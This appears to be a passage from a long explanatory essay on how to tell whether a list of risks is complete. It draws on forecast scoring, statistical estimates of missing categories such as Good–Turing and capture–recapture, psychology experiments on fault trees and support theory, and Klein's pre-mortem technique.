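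To find what the list missed, we have to check it against important developments of the following decade, because grading the 15 topics only assesses what was included. One possible omission is a fungus, described by scientists in 2013, that nearly wiped out the fire salamanders of the Netherlands. None of the 15 topics was a wildlife disease. Another is the use of CRISPR gene editing to build *gene drives*, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and could eliminate a pest or a species. The nearest topic on the list was "artificial life", which was about building new organisms.

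Both developments were imaginable in 2009. Biologists knew that a related fungus was killing frogs around the world, and the geneticist Austin Burt had proposed a form of gene drive in 2003. The scan may have missed only the specific fungus, since the wider problem was too familiar for a scan of little-known issues. Gene drives look more like an unshared risk, or one that participants knew about and ranked too low. The discarded long list would help distinguish these possibilities, which is a good reason for organisers to keep it.

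### Precision and recall

A list can be judged by its *precision*, the share of listed items that turned out to matter, and its *recall*, the share of items that mattered that were on the list. If a scan lists 15 topics, 10 of them become important, and the field has 40 important developments in total, including those 10, then precision is 10 out of 15 (67%) and recall is 10 out of 40 (25%). Recall could be at most 37.5% with a list of 15, even if every topic on it became important.

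A long list usually has better recall and worse precision than a short one. Organisations worried about omissions should care mainly about recall, yet most reviews measure only precision because it is easier. The reviewer already has the items and only needs to look up what became of them. To measure recall, the reviewer has to compile a second list of everything important that happened, and people can disagree about what belongs on it. Reviewers who know the original list may also remember events that match it more easily than those that do not.

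Health services have come closer to measuring both false alarms and misses. England's National Horizon Scanning Centre warned the health service about new drugs and devices that might have a large impact. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004), Simpson, Hyde and colleagues compared its predictions with experts' opinions three to five years later. Of the technologies the centre flagged, 14% had a large impact (precision), and it had flagged 71% of all those that did (recall). These percentages would fit a centre that flagged 35 technologies, of which five had a large impact, and missed two others. With so few important technologies, the recall figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 92%.

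Low precision may be acceptable here, because looking into a drug that comes to nothing does far less harm than being unprepared for an important one. Some apparent false alarms may also have been correct when they were made, since, as Simpson and colleagues point out, an early warning can help a health service control how a technology spreads and so reduce its impact. Risk registers have the same problem, because a danger that people prepared for and prevented looks afterwards like one that never mattered.

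The 71% also covers only technologies the centre had already found and assessed, and measures how well staff picked out the important ones. It excludes any technology they never noticed, so the recall of the whole system, from search to warning, could be much lower.

A rough check on the British register avoids that problem by taking the events from a later document. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) names eight incidents from the previous year that required a response across government. The table compares them with the register's 2013 headings.

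| Incident, 2025 to 2026 | Closest heading in the 2013 register |
|---|---|
| Drought and heat in summer 2025 | Drought, heatwaves |
| Attack on a Manchester synagogue | Attacks on crowded places |
| Storms Chandra, Goretti and Ingrid | Storms and gales |
| Conflict in the Middle East | None |
| Meningitis B outbreak in Kent | Other infectious diseases |
| Attack in Golders Green, London | Attacks on crowded places |
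| Hantavirus outbreak on the ship *MV Hondius* | Other infectious diseases |
| Record heat in June 2026 | Heatwaves |

Seven of the eight plausibly fit under a heading in the 2013 register. The eighth was outside its scope, because the register covered events abroad only if they directly affected the UK.

This is decent evidence that the register covers the emergencies Britain has most often, but much weaker evidence that it covers rare disasters. Eight incidents from one year are unlikely to include a very unusual one, and officials chose which incidents to name. Counting any matching heading is also a lenient test. "Other infectious diseases" would have counted as a match for Covid-19, although the scenario under that heading was far too small.

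### Forecasts of AI progress

A list can also include the right development but mislead planners about its timing. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Most groups had underestimated the pace of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other forecasting questions, made the largest errors. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

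Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it passed $100 billion in July.

Nobody had overlooked these categories, since people had written precise questions about them, with dates and numbers, and the forecasters had considered the answers. The exercise cannot measure omissions, because a development that nobody asked about had no forecast to score. Eighteen months is also a short period, and forecasters whose predictions were too slow this time could be too fast in the next period.

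A register with a time limit can still omit a risk because experts misjudge its timing. Suppose experts expect a dangerous AI capability in seven years and it arrives in three. Officials who list only risks expected within five years will leave it out this year and next, then perhaps add it a year before it arrives. British officials use a shorter period, two years, for malicious risks, on the grounds that such threats change quickly. They could allow for forecasts that place a danger too far in the future by listing it whenever a credible minority of experts expects it within the period, even if the typical forecast is later.

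## Whether a list of risks can be known to be complete

Checking an old list of risks against later events reveals its omissions, but too late to prepare for them. The people who make a list want to know how much is missing while they can still add to it. Philosophers have asked what probability to give to possibilities that nobody has described. Statisticians have looked for ways to use what people have already found to estimate how much they have missed.

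### The catch-all hypothesis

Suppose the museum's managers think the main cause of its next serious loss will be burglars (50%), fire (30%) or flood (20%). The loss will have only one main cause, so the probabilities must add up to 100%. These three already do, which leaves zero for any other cause. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the managers later observe.

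An obvious way to complete a list of risks is to add a catch-all entry, "something else". Several statisticians debated this in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). George Barnard said that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data, because someone with more imagination or information may later suggest another. Leonard Savage replied that "something else" always completes the list. Barnard then asked how likely a penny is to come up heads if "something else" is true. Nobody can say, so no run of heads or tails can count for or against "something else". Dennis Lindley proposed giving the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard answered that "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and that ε might be anything up to 1.

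Savage thought a catch-all for unlisted possibilities was workable if people could believe in good faith that it was improbable. For a risk list, that improbability is in doubt, and people tend to underestimate "all other causes" even when the list includes that entry.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of how much a missing entry can matter. A food inspector tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five test positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. If the inspector initially thought the two equally likely, the probability that the kitchen is careless rises to 99.99997%.

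The inspector then realises that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every dish test positive. Even if contamination had only a 1% chance at the outset, it is now about 98% likely. The inspector's earlier near-certainty followed correctly from a list of two explanations, but the inspector had learned very little about the restaurant.

A catch-all would not have given the inspector a usable answer. If the inspector had reserved 1% for "something else", the chance of five positive tests under that unspecified explanation could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the probability of a careless kitchen could be anything from about 2% to almost 100%.

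Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave the catch-all's probability as an unknown symbol. They follow the philosopher Abner Shimony, who suggested leaving it without a number in 1970. The inspector can still work out that a careless kitchen is about three million times as likely as a careful one, because the unknown quantity cancels out of the comparison. Similarly, managers can rank the dangers on their list without knowing what they have missed, but they cannot work out how safe they are overall.

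Not knowing whether a list is complete also limits what anyone can prove by elimination. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that ruling out a scientific theory's known rivals does not establish the theory if there are plausible alternatives nobody has thought of. Likewise, an AI developer whose model passes tests for every listed danger still needs another reason to think the risk from unlisted dangers is small.

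In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all, "none of the above", is well defined. It has a clear meaning for a pack of cards, because everyone knows which cards remain. To define it for causes of harm, we would need some grasp of all the possible causes, including those we cannot describe.

### Small worlds

A list can still reasonably be treated as complete within a simplified problem, which Savage (1972) calls a *small world*. His example in *Foundations of Statistics* is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. With three choices and two possible states of the egg, six outcomes cover everything that matters. A cook who is unsure whether one bad egg spoils an omelette can add that uncertainty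 and have four states instead of two, but only after thinking of the question.

Savage thought that people could not plan even a picnic by considering every possibility in advance, so they have to work with simplified "small worlds". He could not offer criteria for choosing these small worlds, and believed that the choice might always depend on judgement and experience.

Checking that a small world is consistent does not show that it is a good one. Suppose a woman thinks rain and dry weather equally likely tomorrow, and an observer tries to infer this from her choices between bets that have an umbrella as the prize. The umbrella is worth three times as much to her if it rains. If the observer describes the prize only as "umbrella", her choices can be perfectly consistent and still imply that she puts the chance of rain at 75%, or 3/(3 + 1). Savage proved that such cases can arise. He thought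 the danger of being misled by one was remote, but he could not find a practical test for it, which he called "ground for caution". Reviewers of a risk register can likewise confirm that its entries agree with each other without noticing that it lacks an important distinction.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that economists now apply Savage's theory everywhere, as if all worlds were small. Binmore's example of a large world is finance, where nobody had fully explored the implications of the 2007–2008 credit crunch beforehand. Threat modelling for a new technology looks much more like finance than like Savage's omelette example.

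### Making room for a new category

People who discover a new category have to give it some probability, which they can take from a catch-all if they kept one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors add to the possible causes of a patient's symptoms by splitting it off from "something else". The philosopher John Earman, whom Wenmackers and Romeijn discuss, called this "shaving off" and was dissatisfied with it, partly because later discoveries get ever smaller shares. If a catch-all starts at 10% and each discovery takes half of what is left, the first gets 5% and the fourth gets about 0.6%, although nothing suggests the fourth is less likely to be true.

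Economists have a rule for adding new possibilities that does not need a catch-all. When evidence rules out a possibility, Bayes' rule spreads its probability over the remaining ones in proportion to their current probabilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) applies the same idea in reverse. A new possibility takes probability from all the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. One of the paper's examples is Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but not finding a continent.

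Suppose the museum's managers learn that vapour from the new display cases might corrode the bronzes, and give this a 10% chance of causing the next serious loss. They multiply each old probability by 0.9, so burglary falls from 50% to 45%, fire from 30% to 27% and flood from 20% to 18%, and burglary is still five-thirds as likely as fire.

The managers had to supply the 10% themselves. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) quotes Karni and Vierø's statement that their theory "does not predict the probability of the new events". The theory also gives no estimate of how many more discoveries to expect.

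Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after promising to work late, and you suspect an affair. Another friend suggests the two may be planning a surprise party for you. This would innocently explain what you saw, so an affair should become less likely relative to ordinary friendship.

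The museum could face the same problem. Suppose its managers put burglary at 50% mainly because objects have gone missing over the years. When they think of theft by staff, they realise it would explain most of those losses.

| Cause of the next serious loss | Before | After, keeping the old ratios | After, reconsidering the missing objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglars | 50% | 32.5% | 15% |
| Fire | 30% | 19.5% | 30% |
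| Flood | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| Theft by staff | Not listed | 35% | 35% |

If the managers keep the ratios between their old estimates, the probability of fire falls by about a third, although nobody has learned anything about the wiring. A defender of the rule could say that the managers should first assign some probability to staff theft and then revise again to account for the missing objects. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, because no new evidence has arrived. They still accept the rule when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare, as with the corroding bronzes. After a surprise, it therefore makes sense to ask which existing estimates depended on leaving out the new category.

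None of this settles how large the catch-all should be. Steele and Stefansson observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that people seem to learn where to expect new possibilities, even though the possibilities themselves surprise them. The most direct way to learn this is to keep count of past surprises.

### Good–Turing estimation

Suppose an organisation has recorded 100 incidents and sorted them into categories, and five of those categories contain exactly one incident. Each of those five incidents would have been of a new kind to someone who had seen only the other 99. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is therefore about 5 in 100. This probability is called the missing mass, and the *Good–Turing estimate* of it is the number of categories seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on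 an idea of Alan Turing's.

If a category has probability *p* of occurring in any given event, its chance of occurring exactly once in *n* events is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Adding this up over all categories gives the expected number seen once. Dividing that number by *n* leaves the sum of *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), in which each term is a category's probability multiplied by its chance of not having appeared in *n* − 1 events. The sum is therefore the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 events, which is close to the expected missing mass after *n*. The method doesn't require knowing how many categories exist or how common each one is.

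The estimate's precision depends on the sample size. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error in the worst case is about 0.62 divided by the number of incidents. With 100 incidents, the typical error is about 8 percentage points, which is larger than the 5% estimate itself. With 10,000, it is about 0.8 points.

The answer also depends on how finely people divide the categories. The eight emergencies that the British government named for 2025 and 2026 fall into five groups: heat and drought, attacks on crowded places, infectious disease, storms, and conflict abroad. Only storms and conflict abroad occur once, so the estimated missing mass is 2/8, or 25%. If meningitis and hantavirus count as separate categories, four categories occur once and the estimate doubles to 50%. Eight events are far too few for a reliable estimate, but even with a large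 sample, someone would still have to choose how finely to divide the categories.

The missing mass, which is the probability that the next event belongs to a category not yet observed, is not the same as the chance of an unlisted event, because a list can include categories that have never occurred. The British register, for example, included a terrorist nuclear device. The missing mass can also be too lenient, because it treats a category as covered after a single occurrence. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper on machine-learning systems, sets a minimum number of examples for each situation a system may meet and estimates how much of the system's use occurs in situations with fewer examples than that.

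### Capture–recapture

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish. Analysts can apply the same reasoning, called *capture–recapture* estimation, to hazards.

Suppose two teams examine a system independently. Team A lists 20 hazards and team B lists 15, with 10 in common. Team A therefore found two-thirds of team B's hazards. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards, the total is 30. The teams listed 25 different hazards between them, so there are an estimated five that neither team found.

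The estimate depends on someone's judgement of when two entries describe the same hazard. If a strict reader matches 8 pairs, the estimated total rises to about 38, with roughly 10 still to find. If a more lenient reader matches 12, the total is 25, with 2 still to find.

Researchers introduced capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections after 10 Years Research*. Several inspectors separately list the defects they find in the same document, and the overlap between their lists is used to estimate how many remain undetected. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* explains that managers can use this estimate to decide whether to inspect the document again. The method suits a finished document well because the defects don't change during inspection.

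Even so, capture-recapture estimates have often been too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) attributes underestimation to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and reports better results with a correction based on experience. In *Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, a study of requirements documents from a university course, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

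### When both teams have the same blind spot

The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a hazard the first team found than one it missed. Keeping the teams in separate rooms does not guarantee this. Suppose a system has 50 hazards, and both teams use a checklist that covers 30 of them. The other 20 arise only when several copies of the system interact, which neither team considers. Team A finds 20 of the 30 on the checklist and team B finds 15, with 10 in common.

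| | Estimate from the two lists | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Total hazards | 30 | 50 |
| Hazards found | 25 | 25 |
| Hazards still missing | 5 | 25 |
| Share found | 83% | 50% |

The teams' lists would be the same if the system had only 30 hazards, so no formula applied to them could show whether there are more. A third team with the same checklist would only increase confidence in the wrong total.

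Even a partial blind spot can make the estimate far too low. Suppose two teams examine a system with 20 obvious hazards, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each team finds 22 hazards, and 16.6 of these are on both lists. The formula then gives an estimated total of about 29, when the true total is 60. Most of the overlap comes from the obvious hazards, but it lowers the estimate of how many hazards remain unfound. Overlap between the lists of real analysis teams therefore cannot by itself show whether the teams searched thoroughly or merely share the same habits.

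Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If one examines the wiring and the other the staff, they may find only two hazards in common, and the estimated total rises to 20 × 15 / 2 = 150.

### Severity and changing populations

Both methods count categories or events but don't measure how much harm they do. The five hazards estimated to be missing could be five loose floor tiles, or four loose tiles and a gas leak. A missing mass of 5% might refer to small accidents that cost £1,000 each or to a disaster that closes the organisation. Rare, severe categories are also the least likely to appear in a sample.

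Good–Turing estimation also assumes that events are independent draws from an unchanging population. Criminals who copy a successful attack violate the independence assumption. If 60 of 100 recorded incidents are copies of one attack, the record contains about 41 independent events. If five categories appear only once, the estimate should be nearer 12% than 5%. The calculation also omits incidents that nobody notices or reports.

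A new AI capability breaks the second part. Suppose a developer has recorded 1,000 incidents involving a chatbot that can only write text, and 10 categories have occurred only once, so the estimated missing mass is 1%. The developer then releases a version that can run commands on users' computers. This ability soon causes 30% of all incidents, and those incidents fit none of the old categories. The first incident after the change has about a 31% chance (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01) of being a new kind. The 1% estimate may have been accurate for the old chatbot, but the developer could not have foreseen the change from the old records.

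The developer could start a new count whenever the system gains an important ability. That would be more honest, but the sample would be smallest just after release, when the developer most needs the estimate. A hazard analysis of the old version has the same problem, since neither team examined the new version.

### What the estimates can support

Shared blind spots, copied attacks, unreported incidents and new capabilities all tend to make an estimate of the number of missing risks too low. A high estimate is therefore more trustworthy than a low one, provided that the categories are not extremely narrow and the teams did not divide the work between them. Two teams that each list 20 hazards and agree on only four have good reason to keep looking, whereas agreement on 19 could mean either that they found nearly everything or that similar training led them to miss the same hazards.

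Statistical theory has a similar asymmetry. Ecologists use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao to estimate the minimum number of species they have not yet seen. It squares the number of species seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If five risk categories have been seen once and two have been seen twice, the estimated minimum is about six more (25/4). No formula gives a maximum without further assumptions. A thousand unknown categories, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing any given incident, would together cause one incident in 1,000. They would probably not appear in a record of 100 incidents, even though any of them could cause a catastrophe.

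A high estimate of the number of missed risks can justify more searching, but a low one does not prove that the list is complete or that the system is safe to release. A second team is most useful if it has different training and a different checklist, because its members are less likely to miss the same risks as the first team.

An estimate can also justify spending money on the catch-all. The museum's photographic catalogue, for instance, would also help after a loss that nobody has imagined. An AI developer can give a new system few permissions at first and keep the means to withdraw it quickly, though withdrawing it does not undo harm that happens before anyone notices the problem.

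## Experiments on noticing what a list leaves out

A catch-all entry is useful only if people give it enough weight. Probability theory cannot determine how much is enough, but psychologists can test whether people give it more weight when large categories are missing. They usually delete categories from a list, show the shortened list to people who have not seen the original, and measure how much more those people attribute to "everything else".

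### The car that fails to start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) used a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, each with specific faults such as corroded battery terminals, and a seventh called "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. Some saw the full diagram, and others saw it with three branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities.

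Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers.

| Cause of the delay | Full diagram (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief branch (29 students) | No battery, fuel or engine branch (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | Removed |
| Starting system | 20% | Removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | Removed | 34% |
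| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | Removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5% | Removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| Share "all other problems" should have received | 8% | 47% | 61% |

The last row adds the removed branches' shares to the original 8%. Students who could not see the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have put 47% under "all other problems" to match those who saw every branch, but they put only 14% there. They gave most of the removed branches' share to the battery, fuel system and engine, which together rose from 53% to 86%.

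In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start overall. Omitting causes can therefore lower people's estimates of the total risk as well as distort how they rank the causes. Participants also judged a diagram with half the causes deleted to be about as complete as the full one (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985, *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*).

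Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience also took the test. Thirteen saw the full diagram and put 6% under "all other problems". Sixteen saw the diagram without starting, ignition and mischief, and put 21.5% there when they should have put 44%. That was less than the 25% of delays that the first group blamed on the ignition system alone.

The mechanics made about 40% of the necessary adjustment, compared with about 16% for students given the same shortened diagram, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to omissions as ordinary people. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

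The car experiment took its "correct" shares from other people's estimates rather than from repair records, so it shows that the groups disagreed but not which group was closer to the truth. The students with the full diagram may have overrated the six named branches because they could see them.

### How complete people think their own lists are

In experiments for the US Navy, reported in *Hypothesis Generation* (1980), Gettys, Manning and colleagues showed participants which courses a university student had taken and asked them to judge what the student's main subject might be. The researchers knew the true probabilities from 166,858 enrolment records. When participants divided the probability between a few named subjects and "all other" subjects, most gave too much to the named ones. Participants who had thought of the subjects themselves overestimated by more than those who received a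 list.

Participants made a smaller error if they first listed some of the subjects that "all other" might contain, or if the researchers showed them examples. In Dubé-Rioux and Russo's *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988), professional managers also underestimated the catch-all category, and generating further causes reduced the error.

Another experiment in the Navy programme came from Tom Mehle's dissertation, *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*. Expert mechanics and undergraduates read descriptions of faulty cars and suggested causes while thinking aloud. The mechanics averaged 3.36 causes per problem and the undergraduates 3.43. Mehle combined everyone's lists and removed the illogical entries, which left 17.8 causes per problem, so a typical participant had found about 19% of them. A mathematical estimate that allowed for causes nobody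 had mentioned raised the total to 21.5.

The participants nevertheless thought their short lists covered most of the possibilities. If one mechanic is 70% sure that the true cause is on a list of three, and another is 70% sure that it is on a list of three different causes, their estimates cannot both be right, because they add up to 140%. When Mehle added up the participants' estimates for the combined list in this way, the total was 504%.

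The number of causes listed does not measure their quality, and the mechanics may have chosen likelier ones. A short list can also be sensible when repairing a car, because someone can try the most probable fault first and think again if that fails. Gettys and colleagues found that people tended to add an explanation only if it could compete with the best one they already had. This is a poor way to compile a risk register, because an unlikely risk may still matter if it could do enough damage.

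### Why people underrate what they cannot see

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error.

- *Availability*: people judge a category by the examples that come to mind, and "all other problems" is a poor reminder of ignition faults.
- *Ambiguity*: the boundaries between branches may be unclear. Someone who sees no ignition branch could reasonably count a worn spark plug as an engine problem.
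- *Credibility*: people may assume that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes.

Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the diagram was, and separately recorded which causes people could think of. It matters which explanation is right because each suggests a different remedy. Better reminders would help if the missing causes didn't come to mind, and clearer definitions would help if the categories were ambiguous. If the diagram's credibility were the problem, readers would need to know how its makers had searched and what they had excluded.

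The university experiments support the availability explanation, since participants gave the catch-all more weight after putting examples in it. However, asking for many examples can reduce that weight. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than those who had to produce fewer. They found the longer task harder, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. In further experiments, this effect appeared mainly in people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled.

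A manager who runs out of ideas after ten minutes has learned little about how many dangers remain. Asking several knowledgeable people for a few examples each would be better.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such errors in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If A and B are descriptions of two possibilities, exactly one of which is true, the judged probability of A is

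P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. Naming the parts of a category, which psychologists call *unpacking*, usually increases its support. It may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make familiar ones more prominent. People typically give a higher probability to death from "natural causes, including heart disease, pneumonia or lung cancer" than to death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

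Suppose the managers of the riverside museum judge whether its next serious loss will come from water. The support values below are invented.

| Description of water damage | Description of the alternative | Support for each | Judged probability of water damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" | "Anything else" | 20 and 60 | 25% |
| "River flood, burst tank, leaking roof or other water" | "Anything else" | 30 and 60 | 33% |
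| "Water" | "Fire, burglary, theft by staff or anything else" | 20 and 100 | 17% |

The estimate nearly doubles between the bottom row and the middle one, with no new information about the building. The car experiment fits the same account. When the researchers removed the ignition branch, its faults became part of an unnamed remainder and lost support, so people assigned more probability to the branches that were still named.

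People often overestimate probabilities when they judge several possibilities one at a time. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes a study in which participants read about a murder with five suspects and judged the probability that each was guilty. The five answers should add up to 100%, but in studies like this they usually add up to more, because each judgement compares one named suspect with a vague group of "the others". Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found the same tendency in medical judgement.

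The total was higher still when participants received more incriminating evidence about every suspect. Brenner and Koehler explain that a strong case for one possibility makes people less likely to think through the alternatives individually. In a simple version of their model, people discount the alternatives in proportion to the support for that possibility. Suppose each of five suspects has a support of 10 and people discount the other four by 20%. Each suspect then gets a probability of 10/(10 + 32), or about 24%, and the total is 119%. If better evidence doubles everyone's support to 20, the discount doubles to 40%. Each suspect then gets 20/(20 + 48), or about 29%, and the total rises to 147%.

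By analogy, detailed evidence for every entry in a risk register might make unlisted dangers seem even less likely. This is only an inference, because the murder had a fixed set of suspects, while the dangers an organisation could face are open-ended.

One objection is that researchers give a hint when they name something, so people are sensible to raise their estimates. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked each person to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The digit was obviously not a hint, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

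The theory does not fit every result. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, the judged probabilities should add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, and proposed an extension of the theory to explain them. The general tendency of unpacking is therefore well supported, but its effect in a particular case is hard to predict.

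### Splitting a category can inflate it

Support theory also suggests that adding detail can make a risk look too large. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a branch of the car diagram more important when it appeared as two separate branches. If the museum's computer staff divide "computer failure" into eight rows while the buildings manager keeps a single row for fire, the board may conclude that computers are the greater danger. A department that wants a larger budget could exploit this.

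Listing specific risks under the catch-all category has the same drawback. If the managers list twenty strange ways to lose a collection, they may go from ignoring those risks to overrating them. None of the experiments identifies a level of detail that makes estimates accurate in general.

One safeguard is to estimate a category as a whole, then in parts, and compare the answers. If the managers put water damage at 20% but their estimates for the river, the tank, the roof and the pipes add up to 35%, they know at least one answer is wrong. Past losses may help them decide which. Where records are too sparse, keeping both figures is more honest than choosing the more convenient one. Dividing all the main categories in similar detail would also make comparisons fairer.

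### What carries over to real registers

The participants in these experiments worked on small problems, mostly alone and with little at stake. People who write a risk register may have months to work, records of past incidents and colleagues who can correct them, so they could do much better. They also seldom have to estimate what share of the risk lies outside the list, which was the task in the car experiment.

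Working in a group reduces the problem but does not remove it. Gettys and colleagues had some participants guess students' main subjects in groups of four. A group's list had a 43% chance of including the right subject, compared with 34% for one person's list. Combining the lists of four people who had worked separately raised the chance to 54%, so discussion had lost some of the ideas that group members could have contributed.

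The experiments are most relevant to dangers that people know about but fail to recall when they need to. Mechanics, for example, know that ignition systems fail. The results therefore help explain how a hotel manager who remembers SARS could approve a risk register that omits pandemics. They are much less relevant to excluded risks, or to unimagined ones, which people cannot be reminded of.

### Using a ready-made taxonomy

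People given a finished risk taxonomy, like the students given the shortened diagram, may not notice what is missing. But a list can remind people of dangers they would otherwise forget. Gettys and colleagues also tested this kind of prompting, building a computer aid that suggested subjects other people had associated with the same courses. With the aid, the chance that a list included the right subject rose from 48% to 57% for students and from 51% to 60% for professional course advisers. Both results were still well below the 89% that the best possible list would have scored.

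An existing answer can also narrow the search for others. In another of their experiments, participants had to identify a place with unusual smells that people visited briefly and that was open only during business hours. Those who had first considered a bakery tended to suggest places such as restaurants and flower shops, while those who had first considered a rubbish dump were more likely to think of chemical plants and sewage works. The bias almost disappeared among people who found an answer that fitted the clues "for another reason".

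It therefore makes sense for people to write lists separately before they open the taxonomy, and to combine the lists before discussing them. They can then compare the combined list with the taxonomy to find what each is missing. This order is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it on risk taxonomies, but it takes little effort to try. Before estimating how much risk remains under "other", the group should name several things that might belong there, including some that would cause harm in a different way from everything already listed.

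## Experiments on pre-mortems and other group techniques

People sometimes think of a risk the group has missed but don't mention it, because they don't want to seem disloyal or because the conversation has moved on. Psychologists and intelligence agencies have designed group exercises to deal with this. Experiments give fairly good evidence that some of these exercises change what people write down or how confident they feel, but there is much less evidence that they help groups find whole categories of risk.

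### How a pre-mortem works

Gary Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) presents a pre-mortem as the opposite of a post-mortem, because the team explains an imagined failure while it can still save the project.

1. The director briefs the staff on the plan.
2. The director announces that the move has failed spectacularly. The staff have to accept this, so nobody argues about whether it could happen.
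3. For a few minutes, everyone silently writes down every reason they can think of. Klein especially wants the reasons that people would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. The project manager later goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

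Klein's main example is of a risk that had not been shared with the team. The team was planning software for military air-campaign planners, and one member had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting. In the pre-mortem, he pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. It then emerged that the developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

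Asking people to assume failure makes criticism part of the task, so speaking up feels less like disloyalty. This protects them only partly, because they read out their own reasons. A storeroom assistant who suspects the curator of selling coins would have to say so in front of the curator. The director could collect the written reasons anonymously, but would then find it harder to ask a writer for details.

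The exercise also directs people towards reasons the plan might fail, but a plan can succeed and still do harm. The museum could move on time and within budget, and visitors could then fall ill from bacteria in the new building's cooling system. Staff explaining a failed move may never think of that. Klein's procedure has no step for such cases, but a leader could add a second round in which people imagine that the project met all its goals and seriously hurt someone.

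### The 30% claim

Klein's article says that 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that treating an event as something that has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Other papers, such as *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), repeat the claim, including the word "correctly".

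Collins explains in *The premortem* that Mitchell and her colleagues found people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, including whether they were correct.

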